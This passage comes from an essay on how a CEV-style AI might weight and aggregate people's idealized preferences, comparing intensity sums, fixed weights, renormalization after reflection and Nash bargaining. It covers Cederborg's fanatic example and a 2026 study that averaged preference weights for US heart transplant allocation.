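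Equal weights can also have odd effects when people care about each other. Suppose Bob cares only about his own interests, while Ann has come to value the average of her interests and his. Adding their utilities gives Bob's interests a weight of 1.5 and Ann's a weight of 0.5. Reflection that made Ann kinder would therefore have cut her influence relative to Bob's by two thirds, at least where their interests conflict. The commenter who gave this example wanted the altruist to get extra weight.

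Like Harsanyi's theorem, Mennen's argument takes everyone's preferences as fixed, so it doesn't connect the weights before and after reflection. The commenter who assumed that extrapolation comes first was in effect choosing the individual-first order.

### Dai's objection

Wei Dai asked in the comments what happens if the AI must also leave nobody with lower expected utility than they would have without it. Suppose one agent gets 1 unit of utility if at least 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 if at least 90% becomes staples. Without the AI they would fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. If the AI made only paperclips or only staples, one agent would get 0, which is less than the 0.3 it would expect without the AI. The AI therefore has to prefer a coin toss between the two to either result for certain. As in Diamond's objection to Harsanyi, no vNM ranking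 can prefer a lottery to each of its possible outcomes.

One commenter found the requirement unreasonable because it would protect a kidnapper's interest in keeping a captive. Dai replied that CEV may be more about cooperation than altruism. People who expect to lose from an AI have a reason to shut it down, and its designers don't decide who has that power.

Another reply was that the AI may make some people worse off as long as nobody can predict who they will be. Dai agreed, but only if people couldn't predict this even with full knowledge of the design. Otherwise they could study the design and try to stop the project if they found it would make them worse off.

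Yudkowsky suggested tossing the coin first and then building an AI that maximizes only paperclips or only staples. Either AI would satisfy the vNM conditions, and before the toss both agents would have a 50% chance of getting what they want. Dai thought this was technically sound but unsatisfying, because the agents have to work out the right lottery themselves and the AI never represents their joint preferences. The suggestion answers the narrower worry that fairness and a vNM machine are incompatible, but it leaves the question of weights open because someone still has to choose the odds.

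There are four main ways to choose the weights, and each has something going for it that the others lack.

### Letting idealized intensities decide

We could measure everyone's idealized utilities in a common unit and add them without rescaling. If Ann has come to care three times as much about the choice between A and B, her stronger preference counts in full and A wins. The best argument for this is that people may learn from reflection how much things matter, and a rule that ignores intensity loses part of what they learned.

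It can also protect those who can't speak for themselves. Arbital predicts that few people would get much out of hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it. If 1% of people object 100 times as strongly as each of the others approves, the objectors win by 100 to 99.

The main drawback of this answer is that it requires a unit of utility that keeps its meaning while people change, and a mistake in the unit changes everyone's influence. The answer also gives the most power to whoever cares most after reflection, whether they are wise or fanatical.

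### Fixing the weights beforehand

If we set the weights before anyone reflects, people can agree to them without knowing who will benefit. Arbital gives the analogy of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Each would object to an AI with the other's number built in, but both might accept one that works out the mass from evidence. Similarly, Alice and Bob might both accept equal weights for everyone alive before anyone knows what their idealized selves will want.

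An anonymous commenter on the same page doubts that equal weights are such an obvious point of agreement. Someone rich might propose weights based on present influence, someone old-fashioned might include everyone who has ever lived, and someone with many children might include future generations. The commenter also points out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. These people most need a reason to agree if the aim is to avoid a fight.

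Fixed weights also need a scale. Taking it from normalized present utilities cancels the differences in range that people start with, but we still have to track the unit through reflection, as we do when we rely on intensities. The main drawback of fixed weights is that they preserve accidents of timing, such as who had already thought hard about their worst outcome.

### Normalizing again after reflection

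The post *CEV-inspired models* gives a simple method of this kind. The AI works out what each person would choose in many situations and how they would resolve any inconsistencies if asked. It then range-normalizes each person's expected utility over everything the AI could do, and adds the results.

The best argument for this approach is that it needs no comparison of feelings and nobody gains influence just by coming to feel more strongly. Its main drawback is that people's weights depend on outcomes nobody would choose, as happened when Ann learned to dread D.

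One suggested remedy is to normalize only over options on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no alternative is better for one person without being worse for another. This removes D if nobody wants it to happen, but fails if somebody does.

Another commenter notes that people would have a reason to change their own preferences in advance. By flattening the top and bottom of their utility function, they could make it steeper around the outcomes they expect. An AI that reads people's minds would prevent them from lying about their preferences, but not from changing them in this way.

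### Bargaining from a baseline

We could avoid choosing weights by asking what people would agree to, given what happens if they don't agree. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the outcome without an agreement. Tripling Ann's utilities triples this product for every option, so it doesn't change which option maximizes it.

Suppose Ann and Bob's baseline is that a coin toss makes one of them dictator. Ann would choose A and Bob would choose C, so each expects 5. The Nash bargain is then a lottery with an 11/12 chance of B and a 1/12 chance of C, which gives Ann 5.5 and Bob about 5.4.

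In *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, Diffractor explains that we can always work backwards from a Pareto-optimal outcome to weights that would justify it. Here, the bargain mixes B and C, so the weights must make them tie. With a weight of 1 for Ann and 1.2 for Bob, B and C are each worth 12 and A is worth 10.

Now suppose that without a deal Ann and Bob would fight. Ann would win 20% of the time and Bob 70%, and otherwise both would get nothing. The baseline is then 2 for Ann and 7 for Bob, and the Nash bargain gives C a 53% chance instead of 8%. The weights are still 1 and 1.2, because B and C must still tie. With these weights, both bargains have the same weighted sum as C for certain. This is another form of Dai's point that an AI can have the right weights and still be unable to work out from them which lottery was fair.

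The best argument for bargaining is that everyone has a reason to accept the result. Its main drawback is that it gives powerful people more influence, as Bob's success in the fight shows. One commenter on *CEV-inspired models* objected that simulated bargaining favours the rich and powerful. Another replied that some people are rich because they saved, but wealth can equally come from an inheritance, a lottery or a robbery, and it gives the same bargaining power whatever its source.

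### Cederborg and the random dictator

Giving everyone an equal chance of being dictator seems to solve this problem, because the strong then start with no advantage over the weak. Bostrom's parliament works in roughly this way, since its delegates have to negotiate as if chance would decide the vote, though it doesn't. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) shows that this approach gives enormous leverage to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer.

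Imagine 99 ordinary people and one fanatic who thinks that the rest deserve punishment:

| | Good future | Lesser punishment | Maximum punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 99 | 1 | −9 | −10,000 |
| The fanatic | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If each person has a 1% chance of becoming dictator, an ordinary person's expected utility is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −99.01, and the fanatic's is 0.01. Everyone would therefore prefer the lesser punishment for certain to a randomly chosen dictator, and the fanatic's preferences are sincere. Cederborg argues that the lesser punishment could be almost arbitrarily terrible, as long as the AI can think of something far worse.

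How much the fanatic gets depends on the bargaining rule. Nash's rule weakens the effect of the threat, but a severe enough threat still works. In this example, the rule gives the lesser punishment a 12% chance and the good future 88%. If the maximum punishment were worth only −100, the lesser punishment would have a 2% chance, and at −100,000 the lesser punishment would be certain.

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a 2023 note on Arbital. If 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, then choosing a dictator at random gives the others slightly negative expected utility. He concluded that this is more than enough reason not to use random dictatorship as the baseline for bargaining.

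Range normalization has the same weakness. The maximum punishment stretches each ordinary person's range to 10,001, so moving from the good future to the lesser punishment lowers each of their scores by about 0.001, or 0.1 in total. The fanatic's score rises by 0.5, so the lesser punishment gets the higher total. Leaving out options that are worse for everyone doesn't help, because the maximum punishment is the fanatic's favourite and so lies on the Pareto frontier.

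A plain sum in a common unit does much better. The 99 people would lose 990 units in total from the lesser punishment, so the sum would favour it only if the fanatic gained more than that. This is the strongest case for comparing intensities, despite the difficulty, because rules that avoid comparison can treat people who are terrified of one outcome as if they hardly cared about the others.

Cederborg proposes changing which preferences count. The AI should ignore a preference about another person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of counting it. The fanatic can then no longer threaten anyone. The rule resembles Harsanyi's exclusion of spite, except that it also considers whether the person the preference is about would approve. But it could exclude a victim's wish to see an attacker locked up, because that preference is about the attacker,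 who may not approve.

He thinks the problem extends beyond parliaments. In any AI that does what a group wants, Steve has one share among billions in deciding which preferences about him count. This complaint also applies to a weighted sum, although a weighted sum at least counts Steve's own suffering at its full size.

### Influence through the design of reflection

Whoever designs the reflection process can shift influence without changing the weights. If the outcome depends on how intense people's preferences are, a designer may make A win by letting Ann dwell on what she loves about A for a little longer than Bob dwells on C. The same is true if the weights are fixed before reflection but later changes in intensity still count. Normalizing again after reflection prevents this, but the designer can then reduce Ann's influence over everything else by showing her a terrible new possibility,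 which widens her range. If people bargain instead, the designer can influence what they fear would happen if the talks broke down.

Yudkowsky admitted that the programmers' choices would make huge differences, and that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision. He thought that programmers who disliked the result should be allowed at most about three attempts at a definition, and that trying more to find an answer they liked would be gerrymandering. By his count, three attempts give the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, which is just enough to choose between A, B and C.

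We could ask the idealized people how to idealize and add up preferences. A commenter on *CEV-inspired models* suggests running a first version of CEV, asking it how the next version should combine preferences, and repeating. The answers might converge, cycle or become absurd, and if they converge, the result could depend on the first version. Yudkowsky, who also wanted the process to be able to rewrite itself, accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different stable ones. In *Preferences*, a thesis outline that treats extrapolation and aggregation as separate steps, Vallinder asks whether any single method of aggregation would suit every method of extrapolation. None of the four answers here seems likely to, since each is vulnerable to a different kind of change.

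### Averaging preferences about heart transplants

Applied systems already have to choose a scale, even when they don't idealize anyone's preferences. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare possible results for the whole US system of allocating donor hearts. Each result listed six measures, including the years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list and the distance each heart travels. About 40 comparisons per person were enough to estimate how much that person cared about each measure. The 26 people who finished came from academic communities.

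The researchers treat each person's six numbers as an arrow, scale every arrow to length 1 and take the average. They state that averaging requires a common normalization, and that they could instead have made each person's numbers add up to 1. The choice affects the result. Suppose one person cares only about years of life, and another cares equally about years of life and survival on the waiting list. The average puts 71% of the weight on years of life if every arrow has length 1, and 75% if each person's numbers add up to 1.

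These are closely related to the two familiar normalizations. If each measure can run from 0 to 1 regardless of the others, making a person's numbers add up to 1 is range normalization, because their best possible result is then worth 1 and their worst 0. If the measures vary independently and by equal amounts, giving every arrow the same length is variance normalization.

The averaged weights, rescaled to add up to 1, were 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and between 0.04 and 0.12 for each of the other four measures. Zilberstein and colleagues then trained a policy to maximize the averaged utility. In a simulation based on records from 2019, this policy achieved 95% of what perfect foresight would have allowed, while the existing policy achieved 66%.

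US lung allocation already ranks patients by a weighted score, but its weights come from asking people how they value attributes of individual patients. Zilberstein and colleagues object that this confuses means with ends. Asking people about results instead leaves the simulation to determine which policy produces which results. The same facts then apply to everyone's preferences, so it makes no difference whether they are applied before or after the preferences are averaged.

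The study has no step in which people reflect on the ends themselves. The weights they gave to survival on the waiting list varied a good deal, with an average of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so reflection could change the average. If the researchers added such a step and rescaled the arrows afterwards, someone who came to care more about survival on the waiting list would shift the average towards it, but someone who came to care twice as much about all six measures would leave the average unchanged.
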